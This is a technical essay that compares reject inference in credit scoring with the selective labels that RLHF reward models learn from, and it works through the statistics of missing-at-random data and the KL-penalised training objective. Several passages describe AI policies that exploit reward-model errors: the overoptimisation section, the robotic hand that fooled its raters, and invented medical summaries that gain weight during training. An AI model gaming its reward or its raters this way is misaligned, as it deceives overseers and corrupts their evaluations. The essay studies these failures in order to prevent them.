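# Reward models trained only on outputs the policy chose to produce

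## Missing loan outcomes and missing ratings of AI outputs

Lenders commonly use a statistical model to help decide loan applications, and they fit it to loans they have already made. Suppose a lender approves 30% of applicants, and 5% of those borrowers default. Out of 1,000 applicants, 300 get a loan and 15 of them default. The other 700 never had a loan to repay, so the lender's records are consistent with a default rate among all 1,000 as low as 1.5%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, or as high as 71.5%, if none would have. If the lender's screening is better than chance, the 700 are a riskier group than the 300, but the lender can't tell from its records how much riskier.

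Developers of AI systems such as chatbots have a similar gap in their data. People rate outputs that the system produced, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer then trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Outputs that the system never produced have no ratings. Credit researchers have published on their version of the problem since at least the 1980s, and they call their attempts to correct for it "reject inference". It is not obvious how much of what they learned applies to reward models.

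### Accepts, rejects and selective labels

A scorecard is a model that estimates, from an applicant's features, the probability that the applicant will default. The lender gives loans to applicants whose estimated risk is below a cutoff. These applicants are called accepts, and the lender eventually learns whether each one repaid. The rest are called rejects. The lender has their application forms but no labels for them, where a label is the observed outcome or judgement for one case. Reject inference is any method that uses information on rejects to correct a scorecard fitted to accepts. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) list many such methods in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*. The crudest counts every reject as a default. Some use the existing scorecard to predict the rejects' outcomes and then retrain on those predictions. Others give extra weight to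 the accepts who most resemble rejects.

The two groups can differ a great deal. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses records from Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain. Of the applicants whom Monedo's screening accepted, 39% fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Monedo also approved 1,967 applications at random, and in that group the figure was 66%.

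Missing loan outcomes are one example of a wider problem, which *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. In the paper's bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) illustrates the practical effect with a consulting job for a small-loans company that wanted to compare an AI system with its human loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. When an officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment record. A lender in that position can check whether a new model is right to be stricter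 than the old process, but not whether it is right to be more generous.

### How a reward model gets its ratings

The standard way to train an AI system on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: people give feedback on outputs, the developer fits a reward model to the feedback, and the developer optimises the policy against the reward model. The policy is the AI model in training, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt.

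Take a prompt $x$, say a request to summarise a doctor's notes. The policy generates two summaries, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a person picks the better one. The reward model $r$ reads a prompt together with an output and returns a single number. To connect such numbers with human choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, sets out as follows:

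$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For one comparison, with $y_c$ the chosen output and $y_l$ the losing one, this means making the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

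If the chosen summary scores two points above the other, the model gives the human choice a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points below, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13, so training strongly adjusts the scores towards the opposite order. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. An output that appears in no comparison adds no term to the loss. The reward model can still score it, but that score comes entirely from generalisation.

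In the last step the human raters drop out. The developer uses reinforcement learning to find a new policy $\mu$ that scores well without moving too far from the starting policy $\pi$. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, write the objective in a form that, for a given prompt, comes to

$$\max_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$$

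The first term is the average score of the new policy's outputs. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty weaker. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Casper and colleagues report that language models trained without it often end up producing nonsensical text. This is an extreme form of overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

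The source of the rated outputs matters most for the comparison with lending. An on-policy sample is an output drawn from the current policy. An off-policy sample comes from anywhere else, such as an older version, a different model or a human writer. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, another chapter of the same book, says that reinforcement learning researchers use "on-policy" strictly, for data from the latest version of the policy, while people who collect preference data use it more loosely, for data from the current family of models. Developers prefer on-policy data because each model writes differently, and ratings of outputs from a closely related model are more reliable for the range of outputs over which the policy will be optimised. Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, though reports on early versions of Claude and on Llama 2 describe several rounds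 of training with RLHF.

A drawback of this preference is that when people rate only outputs sampled from the policy, the policy determines which outputs can receive a label.

### Where the two settings match and where they part

| Lending | Reward modelling |
|---|---|
| Applicant's features | Prompt plus output |
| Approval of the loan | Sampling the output and sending it to a rater |
| Repayment or default | Human label |
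| Scorecard | Reward model |
| Reject | Output that the policy does not produce |

The term "rejected" can be confusing here. Engineers who work on reward models use it for the losing output in a comparison. That output has a label, since a person looked at it and preferred the other. A rejected loan applicant corresponds instead to an output that no person saw.

No published work appears to have applied reject inference, by that name, to reward models learned from human judgements. In the closest work, *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at eBay trained a policy that blocks or passes online payments. A payment that an older system blocked can never lead to a chargeback, the reversal that reveals a fraud, so earlier versions of the policy learned only from approved payments. They had a language model write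 the reward as code, with one part for 2.06 million approved payments and another for 3.91 million blocked ones. At a setting that caught 80% of fraud by value, 55.2% of the money the new policy blocked was fraudulent, compared with 50.4% for a policy trained without the blocked payments.

The reward does use rejects, but nobody rates an output. The precision figures are also based on chargebacks, which blocked payments cannot have, so they can't be used to check whether the reward was correct for those payments. The language model's final code used the newest risk model's score as its main evidence about a blocked payment, which is close to lenders' old practice of using a scorecard to predict the outcomes of the applicants it had rejected.

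A second related paper, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), does concern chatbots. It trains reward models on traces such as whether a user copied an answer, and corrects for the fact that satisfied users often copy nothing. The missing labels are for answers the system has produced, and the paper says little about answers the system never gives. The link between rejected loan applicants and unproduced outputs is therefore an analogy that needs justification.

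The analogy between missing loan outcomes and missing ratings is weakest on the cost of obtaining the missing label. To learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, a lender has to lend them money. Kozodoi and colleagues call approving a random sample of applicants very costly because it means lending to high-risk people whom the lender would normally turn away. A developer who needs a rating for an output that the policy avoids can write such an output by hand or get one from another model, then pay someone to rate it. Expert raters are expensive, but a bad summary doesn't harm a patient when it is used only in a rating exercise.

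The developer must still know what to look for. A lender has a file on every rejected applicant, with the same features it holds for accepted ones, but a developer has no such record of the outputs the policy never produced. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about $10^{470}$ possible outputs that are 100 fragments long, which is too many to check for the kinds that the reward model gets wrong.

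Lenders also have some outside evidence about the applicants they reject. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, estimated the risk of rejected US mortgage applicants from whether they defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Among approved applicants, default on those debts correlated closely with default on the mortgage, so the substitute is reasonable but imperfect. No such outside evidence exists for an AI output that no system has produced.

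An AI developer knows far more than a lender about how the selection happened. Dandapanthula and colleagues note that the language model itself gives the probability of any output. Loan officers, by contrast, act on impressions they never write down, and staff overrule scorecards. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of a lender manually rejecting applicants over a court judgment, although the scorecard had passed them. This difference affects whether labels are missing at random or not at random. Labels are missing at random if the visible features fully account for which ones are absent, and not at random if their absence still depends on the outcome after accounting for those features.

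The last difference is that a scorecard has only a limited effect on who applies for a loan, while a reward model affects which outputs it will later score. The developer trains the policy to score well, so if the reward model overrates some kind of output, the policy will tend to produce more of it. People apply for loans for their own reasons, so a lender whose scorecard overrated a few unusual applicants would not normally get many more of them.

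### Four cases

The differences matter more for some scoring errors than for others, so it helps to separate four situations. The examples are invented and continue with the assistant that summarises doctors' notes.

- (a) An overrated output that the policy rarely produces yet. The reward model gives high scores to summaries that fill gaps in the record with confident, made-up detail, but the policy writes such a summary only once in 10,000 attempts.
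- (b) A rightly penalised output that the policy has learned to avoid. Early versions sometimes left out a drug allergy. Raters marked those summaries down, and the policy stopped writing them.
- (c) A good output that the reward model underrated, so that the policy no longer produces it. Some early summaries pointed out that the notes contradicted each other. The reward model scored them too low and they vanished.
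- (d) A bad output that fools the people who label it. The summary reads well and gets a dose wrong, and raters prefer it because they do not check it against the notes.

In case (a), on-policy ratings fail because the made-up summaries are so rare. About nine in ten batches of 1,000 rated samples will contain none, and the reward model will look sound on everything in those batches. Dandapanthula and colleagues study this situation for developers who correct an automated judge with a small set of expert labels before training against it. If people keep rating outputs as the policy changes, the error may surface. Casper and colleagues expect features with overestimated rewards to become steadily more common in the feedback data. Similarly, a lender discovers that it has overrated a group by lending to it and losing money.

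Cases (b) and (c) most resemble rejected loan applicants. In both, the reward model gives the output a low score, the policy does not produce it, and no new ratings arrive. The developer wants this to continue in (b), but in (c) it means losing something valuable. Ratings of on-policy samples cannot distinguish the two cases, however many the developer collects, so the developer also needs at least some ratings of outputs from other sources.

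Errors of type (c) can also persist. Casper and colleagues warn that underrated features disappear from the feedback data, and that the errors become difficult to correct once the policy stops generating diverse alternatives. Blattner and Nelson describe a similar loop in lending. People with short credit records are harder to score accurately, and those who cannot get loans build up less of a record, so unequal access to loans leads to later disparities in the data.

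Case (b) also carries a risk, though a less obvious one. The low score for summaries that omit an allergy comes from old ratings. If the developer retrains the reward model only on new on-policy samples, the data will contain no such summaries, and their score could drift upwards without anyone noticing.

Case (d) is a measurement error rather than a missing label, because someone rated the output but the rating was wrong. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a robotic hand's attempts to grasp an object from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, because the raters could not distinguish this from a grasp. They also cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

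This problem is less common in lending, though defaults are reported unevenly. It is common in medicine, and *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* states that nobody can detect biased labels from observational data alone. Detecting them usually requires experts in the field or an experiment designed to find them. Reject inference doesn't help, because it assumes the labels on accepted applicants are correct and tries to extend them to rejected ones. A view from a second angle might have exposed the mistake in the ratings of the robotic hand, whereas more ratings from the same camera would have repeated it.

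## Theory: what labels on selected cases can show

Whether accepted applicants reveal anything about rejected ones depends on how the lender chose between them. Let $D=1$ mean that an applicant would default if given the loan, and $D=0$ that the applicant would repay. Let $X$ stand for the features in the scorecard the lender now wants to build, and let $A=1$ mean that the lender approved the application. Labels are missing at random (MAR) if

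$$P(A=1 \mid X, D) = P(A=1 \mid X)$$

Labels are missing at random (MAR) if, among applicants with the same features $X$, future defaulters and future repayers had the same chance of approval. If their chances differed, labels are missing not at random (MNAR). The phrase "at random" is misleading, because approval under MAR can depend very strongly on the features. A lender that refuses almost everyone on a low income still has labels missing at random if $X$ includes income and nothing else connected with repayment influenced the decision.

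Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, note that MAR is equivalent to

$$P(D=1 \mid X, A=1) = P(D=1 \mid X)$$

If labels are missing at random (MAR), accepted applicants with given features default at the same rate as all applicants with those features. The lender can then fit its scorecard to accepted applicants alone and get unbiased estimates, as long as one model of the right form holds for all applicants. The estimates are just less precise, because there are fewer cases. If labels are missing not at random (MNAR), the two default rates differ, and a scorecard fitted to accepted applicants is biased.

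### The default rate that no lender observes

The default rate among applicants with features $X$ is an average over those approved and those refused:

$$P(D \mid X) = P(D \mid X, A=1)\,P(A=1 \mid X) + P(D \mid X, A=0)\,P(A=0 \mid X)$$

The lender can count approvals and rejections, which gives $P(A=1 \mid X)$ and $P(A=0 \mid X)$. Its repayment records give $P(D \mid X, A=1)$. The lender never observes $P(D \mid X, A=0)$, the rate at which the rejected applicants would have defaulted.

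Return to the lender that approves 30% of applicants and sees 5% of them default, and ignore the features for now. If $q$ is the unknown default rate among rejects, then

$$P(D=1) = 0.05 \times 0.30 + q \times 0.70 = 0.015 + 0.70\,q$$

Varying $q$ from 0 to 1 again gives a range of 1.5% to 71.5%. The range is 70 percentage points wide because 70% of applicants were refused, so ten times as many applications under the same approval policy would not narrow it. Statisticians call a quantity partially identified when the observed data are compatible with more than one value. The economist Charles Manski worked out bounds of this kind for selectively observed outcomes in 1989, according to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), but *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the idea to Cochran, who used it for surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave it up because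 the ranges were often too wide to be useful.

Assumptions narrow the range, but some narrow it much more than others. If the lender assumes that rejects are at least as risky as accepts, then $q$ is at least 5%. This raises the lower bound on the default rate of all applicants to 5% but leaves the upper bound at 71.5%.

A more useful assumption limits how far the labels can depart from MAR. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded features, a good risk is at most 1.65 times as likely to be approved as a bad one. Suppose for simplicity that all of the example lender's applicants had identical features. An overall default rate of 71.5% would then mean that the lender had approved every good applicant and only 2% of the bad ones, a ratio of about 48. If the ratio is between 1 and 1.65, the overall default rate must be between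 5% and 8%.

The conclusion is only as reliable as the cap on the ratio, which comes from judgement, not from the data. Even with this cap, real data may support few firm conclusions. Bücker applied it to 5,908 applications from existing customers of a German bank and examined nine scorecard coefficients that were statistically significant when fitted to accepted applications alone. Five kept their sign over the whole permitted range. Once he also allowed for sampling error, only the coefficient for applicants in the lowest credit-bureau class did.

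### Can the rejects' application forms help?

A lender still has the application forms of the people it rejected, but Hand and Henley (1993) concluded in *Can reject inference ever work?* that the distribution of rejected applicants cannot help unless the lender adds further assumptions. Henley's doctoral thesis, *Statistical aspects of credit scoring* (1995), contains the detailed argument.

A common practice is to predict the rejects' outcomes with the accepts-only model and then refit the model to both groups. Henley shows that for linear regression this leaves the coefficients unchanged. Regression picks the coefficients that minimize the squared errors. If each reject's label is the old model's prediction, the old coefficients fit every reject with zero error, and they already fitted the accepts as well as any coefficients could, so they are still the best for the combined data. Similar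 results hold for logistic regression, the usual scorecard model, when each reject is labelled with its predicted probability of default.

The more general part looks at the likelihood, which is the probability of everything the lender has recorded. Under MAR it splits into three factors:

$$L = P(A \mid X) \times P(D_a \mid X_a;\, \beta) \times P(X)$$

Here $\beta$ denotes the scorecard's coefficients, and the subscript $a$ marks accepted applicants. The approval decisions enter through the first factor, and the features of all applicants enter through the last. Only the middle factor contains $\beta$, and it includes no data on rejected applicants, so their application forms don't affect the estimate of $\beta$.

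There is an exception when the lender assumes a particular shape for the distribution of features among good applicants and another among bad applicants. The overall distribution $P(X)$ then also carries information about $\beta$, and several correction methods rely on this. Because the information comes from the assumed shapes, it is wrong if those shapes are wrong.

### Fixed rules, overrides and omitted variables

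Whether labels are MAR depends on how the lender made its old decisions and which features it puts in the new model. The table below summarizes the cases that Banasik and Crook distinguish. Its last column covers selection models, which estimate the approval decision and the default risk together.

| How the lender decided | Are all the default-related reasons in the new model? | Labels | Would a selection model help? |
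|---|---|---|---|
| It followed a scoring rule exactly | Yes | MAR | Not needed |
| It followed a scoring rule exactly | No | MNAR | No |
| Staff overrode the rule in some cases | Yes | MAR | Not needed |
| Staff overrode the rule in some cases | No | MNAR | Possibly |

Henley's thesis shows how much an omitted variable can matter. He had records from a mail-order company that included repayment outcomes even for people whom an earlier scorecard would have refused. In one group, 1,067 applicants had received a county court judgment, a British court's order to pay a debt, within the previous 26 weeks. The earlier scorecard would have accepted 186 of them, and 55% of those turned out to be bad risks. The figure was 82% among the 881 it would have refused, and 77% for the whole group. A new model that used only the date of the judgment would estimate a 55% rate from the accepted applicants and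 apply it to everyone. That rate is too low because the earlier scorecard had also used other features, and the few applicants who passed despite a recent judgment were unusually good risks in other ways.

The payment-fraud reward that Qu and colleagues published in 2026 can have the same weakness. It extends a 2025 version, which was trained only on approved payments, to cover blocked ones. The reward uses scores from the newest risk models, and Qu and colleagues warn that it can carry over an older system's bias when that system blocked a payment because of features the newest models do not observe.

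Chen and Åstebro (2005), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach for Reject Inference*, say it is incorrect to reason that a strict scoring rule leaves labels missing at random, and they classify most reject inference as missing not at random (MNAR). They argue that lenders using a scorecard with real predictive power refuse the applicants who are likely to default, so whether a label is missing is closely related to what it would have been. Their extreme case is a scorecard that separates good from bad applicants perfectly.

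That case is still MAR by the definition above, though. Accepted and rejected applicants differ enormously as groups, but once the features behind the score are known, the approval decision adds no information about repayment. The example has a different problem, because no accepted applicant resembles a rejected one. *Bound and Collapse Bayesian Reject Inference* (Chen and Åstebro, 2003) had already made this point about applicants below a cutoff. For score bands with no observed outcomes, the data provide no valid information about the missing labels, and the estimate depends on the lender's prior assumptions.

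Accepted applicants can therefore stand in for rejected ones only if the labels are missing at random (MAR) and every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. Statisticians call the second condition positivity or overlap, and they call the set of cases with a real chance of being labelled the support. A strict cutoff can satisfy MAR and still leave everyone below it outside the support.

### The corrections and what they assume

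Reweighting, which credit researchers also call augmentation, treats each accepted applicant as a representative of similar people who were refused. The lender first estimates the probability of approval from the features, then fits the scorecard with each accept weighted by

$$w(X) = \frac{1}{P(A=1 \mid X)}$$

*Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an applicant with an 80% chance of rejection, whose weight is $1/(1-0.8)=5$. If 100 such people apply and 20 get loans, each of the 20 stands for five applicants. This works only if the 20 default at the same rate as the 80 rejected applicants would have, so it assumes the labels are missing at random (MAR).

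The method fails when the lender follows its rule exactly. Every applicant above the cutoff then has an approval probability of 1 and a weight of 1, so weighting changes nothing. Applicants below the cutoff have a probability of 0, so their weight would be $1/0$, which is undefined, and none of them were accepted, so there are no cases to weight. Banasik and Crook call it paradoxical that perfect knowledge of the approval process should make the correction fail. The method requires some inconsistency in past decisions, such as overrides, but if the reasons for the overrides predict default and are missing from the new model, the labels are MNAR and the weights are wrong.

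Near-deterministic rules are nearly as bad. The German bank that Bücker studied recorded 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000. It approved 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, and the largest weight came to 307. Statisticians measure the damage with the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision. For this bank it was 342. Dropping the new customers would have improved matters, but they are the people about whom the bank most needed to know.

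Even when weights are available, they may not be worth using. Banasik and Crook point out that if default risk is linear in some feature, a line fitted to the accepted applicants is already unbiased, and weighting only makes it less precise. Weights can help when the true relationship is curved but the lender fits a straight line, because they make the line fit more closely for marginal applicants, where accuracy matters most.

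A lender can use its existing model to label rejects in several ways. It can count each reject as a default or a repayment depending on whether the predicted risk is above or below a threshold, or it can enter each reject twice, once with each outcome, weighted by the predicted probabilities. By Henley's argument, weighting returns the old logistic model if the lender keeps the same features and form. Using a threshold does change the model, but only by treating uncertain predictions as facts. If the threshold is 50%, an applicant with a predicted default risk of 51% enters the data as a certain defaulter. Kozodoi and colleagues note that this can spread the old model's errors, and that extrapolating from accepts is valid under MAR but suffers from omitted variables under MNAR.

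Parcelling is meant to account for rejects being riskier than accepts with similar scores. The lender sorts rejects into score bands, assumes a default rate for each band, and labels that share of the rejects as defaults. For example, if 10% of accepts in a band defaulted and the lender believes that rejects in that band are 1.5 times as likely to default, it labels 15% of those rejects as defaults. Parcelling can work under MNAR, but only if the assumed increase is correct, and the lender's records can't confirm that. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) makes the same point about MNAR in general, that the inference rests entirely on expert judgement and so nobody can test whether the model is appropriate.

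Mixture models use the exception to Hand and Henley's conclusion. They treat the features of all applicants as a blend of two populations:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid \text{good})\,P(\text{good}) + P(X \mid \text{bad})\,P(\text{bad})$$

The lender assumes a shape for each population, commonly the bell-shaped normal distribution. The EM algorithm then alternates between estimating how likely each reject is to be good and using those estimates to update the two distributions. In this method the rejects do contribute, because their features help to locate the two populations. The versions used in credit scoring assume MAR and depend heavily on the assumed shapes. Henley doubted that credit data, with features such as postcode and occupation, fit a multivariate normal distribution, and saw no suitable alternative.

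Selection models are the main attempt to deal with MNAR directly. James Heckman developed the original version for continuous outcomes, and Meng and Schmidt adapted it to yes-or-no outcomes in the bivariate probit model. It has one equation for default and one for approval:

$$d^* = f_1(X_1) + \varepsilon_1, \qquad a^* = f_2(X_2) + \varepsilon_2$$

An applicant defaults if $d^*$ is zero or more, and gets the loan if $a^*$ is zero or more. The error terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ contain whatever the recorded features miss. For example, two applicants may have equally poor forms, but one gets a loan because the officer knows she is reliable. Her $\varepsilon_2$ is high, and if the officer is right, her $\varepsilon_1$ is low. The model estimates the correlation between the two error terms and uses it to correct the default equation.

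This correction requires the errors to follow a joint normal distribution, and in practice the approval equation needs at least one variable that the default equation lacks. The errors must also be correlated. If the lender applied its rule exactly, $\varepsilon_2$ is zero for everybody and can't correlate with anything, so a selection model can't repair a variable omitted after a strict rule, as shown in the table. Mancisidor and colleagues report a further criticism, that the correction fails when selection is strong, as when most outcomes are missing or the errors are highly correlated, even though a lender would most want the correction in those conditions.

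A related approach looks for a shadow variable, a feature that predicts default but had no influence on approval once the true outcome and the other features are taken into account. With the other features held fixed, any link between this feature and approval must run through the outcome, which lets the lender estimate how strongly approval depended on the outcome.

Bücker proves that a lender will rarely have a feature that predicts default but doesn't affect approval. A scorecard fitted to predict default uses every feature that helps, so each of those features affects approval. An earlier analysis of the German bank, which he co-wrote, used months at the current address because it had almost no effect on approval. Re-examination showed that it also had almost no power to predict default. The resulting estimate was that a good risk's odds of approval were 939 times those of a bad risk,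 with a nominal 95% range from 1.6 to about 630,000. Bücker does not claim that this range has the stated coverage, but the data are clearly of little use for estimating how approval depended on creditworthiness.

He accepts that a usable variable might exist, because a feature could matter in a way that the scorecard's formula can't express. For example, both very low and very high values might be risky when the formula allows only a straight line. But to recognise such a feature, the lender must already know something about the default risk it is trying to estimate.

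All of these methods substitute an assumption for the missing term, and most of the assumptions can't be checked using accepted loans. The only direct tests come from lenders that approved applicants they would normally refuse, and in those tests the methods produced modest gains at best.

### Randomly sampled AI outputs are missing at random

The same definitions apply to reward models, although the argument here is reasoning from those definitions and has no experiment behind it. Let $X$ be a prompt $x$ together with an output $y$, let $A=1$ mean that the policy produced the output and a person rated it, and let the label be that person's judgement. The policy chooses an output by drawing word fragments one after another, and the probability of the whole output is the product

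$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability that the policy produces a given output depends only on the prompt and the output's text, both of which are inputs to the reward model. Which output is then produced is a random draw, unrelated to the rater's later judgment. So if the developer draws outputs at random and sends all of them, or a random share, to randomly chosen raters, the labels are missing at random. The developer also knows the sampling probabilities, which a lender would have to estimate.

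Corrections for data missing not at random (MNAR) therefore address a problem that a simple on-policy dataset does not have. A selection model estimates the correlation between the rater's judgement and the unexplained part of the sampling decision. Here that part comes from a random number generator, so it is uncorrelated with the judgement.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) reaches a compatible result by modeling the pair of outputs shown to a rater as a treatment and the rater's choice as its effect. It shows that preference data are enough to recover the true difference in reward between two outputs if three conditions hold. The recorded choice must be the one the rater would make on seeing that pair, no hidden factor may influence both which pair a rater sees and which output the rater prefers, and every pair must have some chance of being shown.

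### Support and misspecification

The requirement that every pair have a chance of appearing is the difficult one for language models. If each of the 100 fragments in an output had a 90% probability, the whole output would have about 1 chance in 38,000 of appearing, and most possible texts are far less likely. No dataset can cover every possible text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore propose a weaker condition called latent positivity. If a limited set of underlying features, such as correctness, length and tone, fully determines how people judge an output, then the data need to cover only the combinations of those features. A reward model can then score an unrated text using rated texts with the same features.

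Even this can fail. In one of their examples, prompts about professional topics always get formal answers, so the data cannot show whether people like formality or like the answers to professional questions. The policy's own behaviour creates such gaps. If an assistant that summarises doctors' notes never points out contradictions in them, no combination that includes "points out a contradiction" appears in the ratings. The identity for the lender then applies with $P(A=1 \mid X)$ equal to zero, and raters could approve of all summaries that point out contradictions or none of them.

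The bounds carry over to a change of policy as well. Suppose that raters approve 90% of the outputs of a familiar kind, and that a newly trained policy produces this kind 80% of the time. The other 20% are of a kind that nobody has ever rated, with an unknown approval rate $q$. The new policy's overall approval rate is then

$$0.90 \times 0.80 + q \times 0.20$$

which lies anywhere from 72% to 92%. As with the lender, more ratings of the familiar kind leave the range just as wide.

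A language model gives nearly every text some probability above zero, unless the developer cuts off unlikely fragments during sampling. Reweighting is therefore usually defined, and a developer can weight each rated output by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. But the weights can become very large. Suppose the old policy writes summaries with made-up detail once in 10,000 attempts, and the new policy writes them half the time. Most batches of 1,000 rated samples from the old policy contain no such summaries, and then no weighting can help. If a batch contains one, that summary gets a weight of 5,000 and each of the other 999 gets a weight of about 0.5. The effective sample size is then 1.2, so the developer would be relying almost entirely on one of the 1,000 ratings. Researchers have tried importance-weighted reward models like this in simulations,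 where they control the distance between the two policies.

The other weak point is the form of the model. Under MAR, a model fitted to the labelled cases is guaranteed to be correct elsewhere only if one model of the right form describes all cases. A linear scorecard may fit the accepted applicants well but miss a bend that begins below the cutoff. A reward model is far more flexible, so it is more likely to be able to represent human judgement. But many different scoring functions agree on all the rated outputs and disagree about the rest, and the ratings cannot be used to identify the right one.

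Henley's argument also applies when a developer has the reward model score unrated outputs and adds those scores to the training data for the next reward model. If the new model has the same form and its training finds the best fit, it will reproduce the old scores, including the mistaken ones. The extra outputs add information only if someone or something other than the old reward model judges them.

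### When ratings are missing not at random

In practice, sampling can depart from random in ways that resemble a loan officer's overrides, for example when the policy acts on information that the reward model does not receive. Suppose the medical assistant can look up a patient's pharmacy record, while the reward model receives only the doctor's notes and the summary. The policy writes "the patient has stopped taking warfarin" only when the pharmacy record supports it, and experts who check the claim find it correct. The reward model therefore learns to score the sentence highly. A later policy that writes the same sentence without looking anything up would receive the same score, but would often be wrong. The labels are missing not at random (MNAR) because, for a given set of notes and a given summary, the chance that the policy sampled the summary depended on whether the sentence was true.

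If the raters can't see the pharmacy record either, their ratings will reflect how plausible the sentence sounds, so some of the labels will be wrong as well.

The rater's identity can cause a similar problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a system whose users rate the answers to their own prompts. Medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and tend to like them. Other users rarely ask such questions, so the data contain few of their ratings of those answers. A reward model trained without the raters' identities will score jargon highly in answers on those topics, regardless of who reads them. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove the link between rater and topic, but experts and other users would still disagree, and a single average score would still hide that disagreement.

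Filtering between sampling and rating can have either effect, depending on what the filter uses. If the developer generates ten summaries for each prompt and sends raters only the two with the highest reward-model scores, the selection depends on the text alone. The labels remain MAR, but low-scoring summaries drop out of the support, and the policy's probabilities no longer equal the chances of receiving a rating. If instead a clinician removes summaries she knows are wrong because she treated the patient, the selection depends on facts outside the text. The remaining summaries are more accurate than their text alone suggests, just as the applicants accepted despite a recent court judgment were better risks than the judgment alone suggested.

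Voluntary feedback is the clearest case of data missing not at random (MNAR), because a user's satisfaction with an answer can determine whether they rate it. The policy's probabilities show how likely the answer was to appear, but not how likely the user was to rate it.

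## Theory: how training makes rare scoring errors common and leaves others hidden

Training changes the policy's probabilities by following the reward model's scores, errors included, and so changes which outputs raters see next.

### What training does to each output's probability

The usual training objective, average score minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and let $\pi(y)$ be the starting policy's probability of output $y$. For any candidate policy $\mu$, writing out the KL divergence and moving the score inside the logarithm gives

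$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_r)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_r(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\mu$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi_r$. Statisticians call $\pi_r$ an exponential tilt of $\pi$.

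With $\beta = 4$, one extra point of score multiplies an output's probability, relative to the other outputs, by $e^4$, or about 55. Two extra points multiply it by about 3,000, whether or not the extra points are a scoring error.

### A worked example

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simple model in which this goes wrong. Suppose 3% of the starting policy's outputs are bad, spread evenly over 100 different ones. Good outputs have a true value of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. Bad outputs have a true value of −1, but the reward model gives them +1. In a random sample of the starting policy's outputs, the reward model is right 97% of the time.

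Training at $\beta = 4$ gives the bad outputs a combined weight of $0.03 \times e^4 = 1.64$ and the good ones a weight of 0.97, so the bad share rises from 3% to $1.64/(1.64+0.97)$, or about 63%.

Suppose the developer first buys 256 expert labels on outputs from the starting policy and replaces the reward model's score with the true value wherever there is a label. The sample will contain about 8 bad outputs, occasionally including a repeat, so the labels correct the scores of about 7 of the 100 bad outputs. The other 93 keep their score of +1, and training still raises the bad share to about 61%.

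Finding all 100 takes about 17,300 random draws on average, because 97% of the labels go to good outputs. It would take about 520 if every draw came from the bad outputs. More generally, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that $K$ equally likely bad outputs with total probability $\varepsilon$ require on the order of $(K/\varepsilon)\log K$ on-policy labels. Their alternative sampling method needs on the order of $K \log K$, and no other distribution of independent draws can improve on that order.

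In this model, a label changes the score of one output and no other. A real reward model that learned to penalise one invented blood pressure would probably penalise others too. It is therefore more realistic to read $K$ as the number of separate kinds of error, which could be much smaller than the number of bad texts.

### Which outputs to label before training

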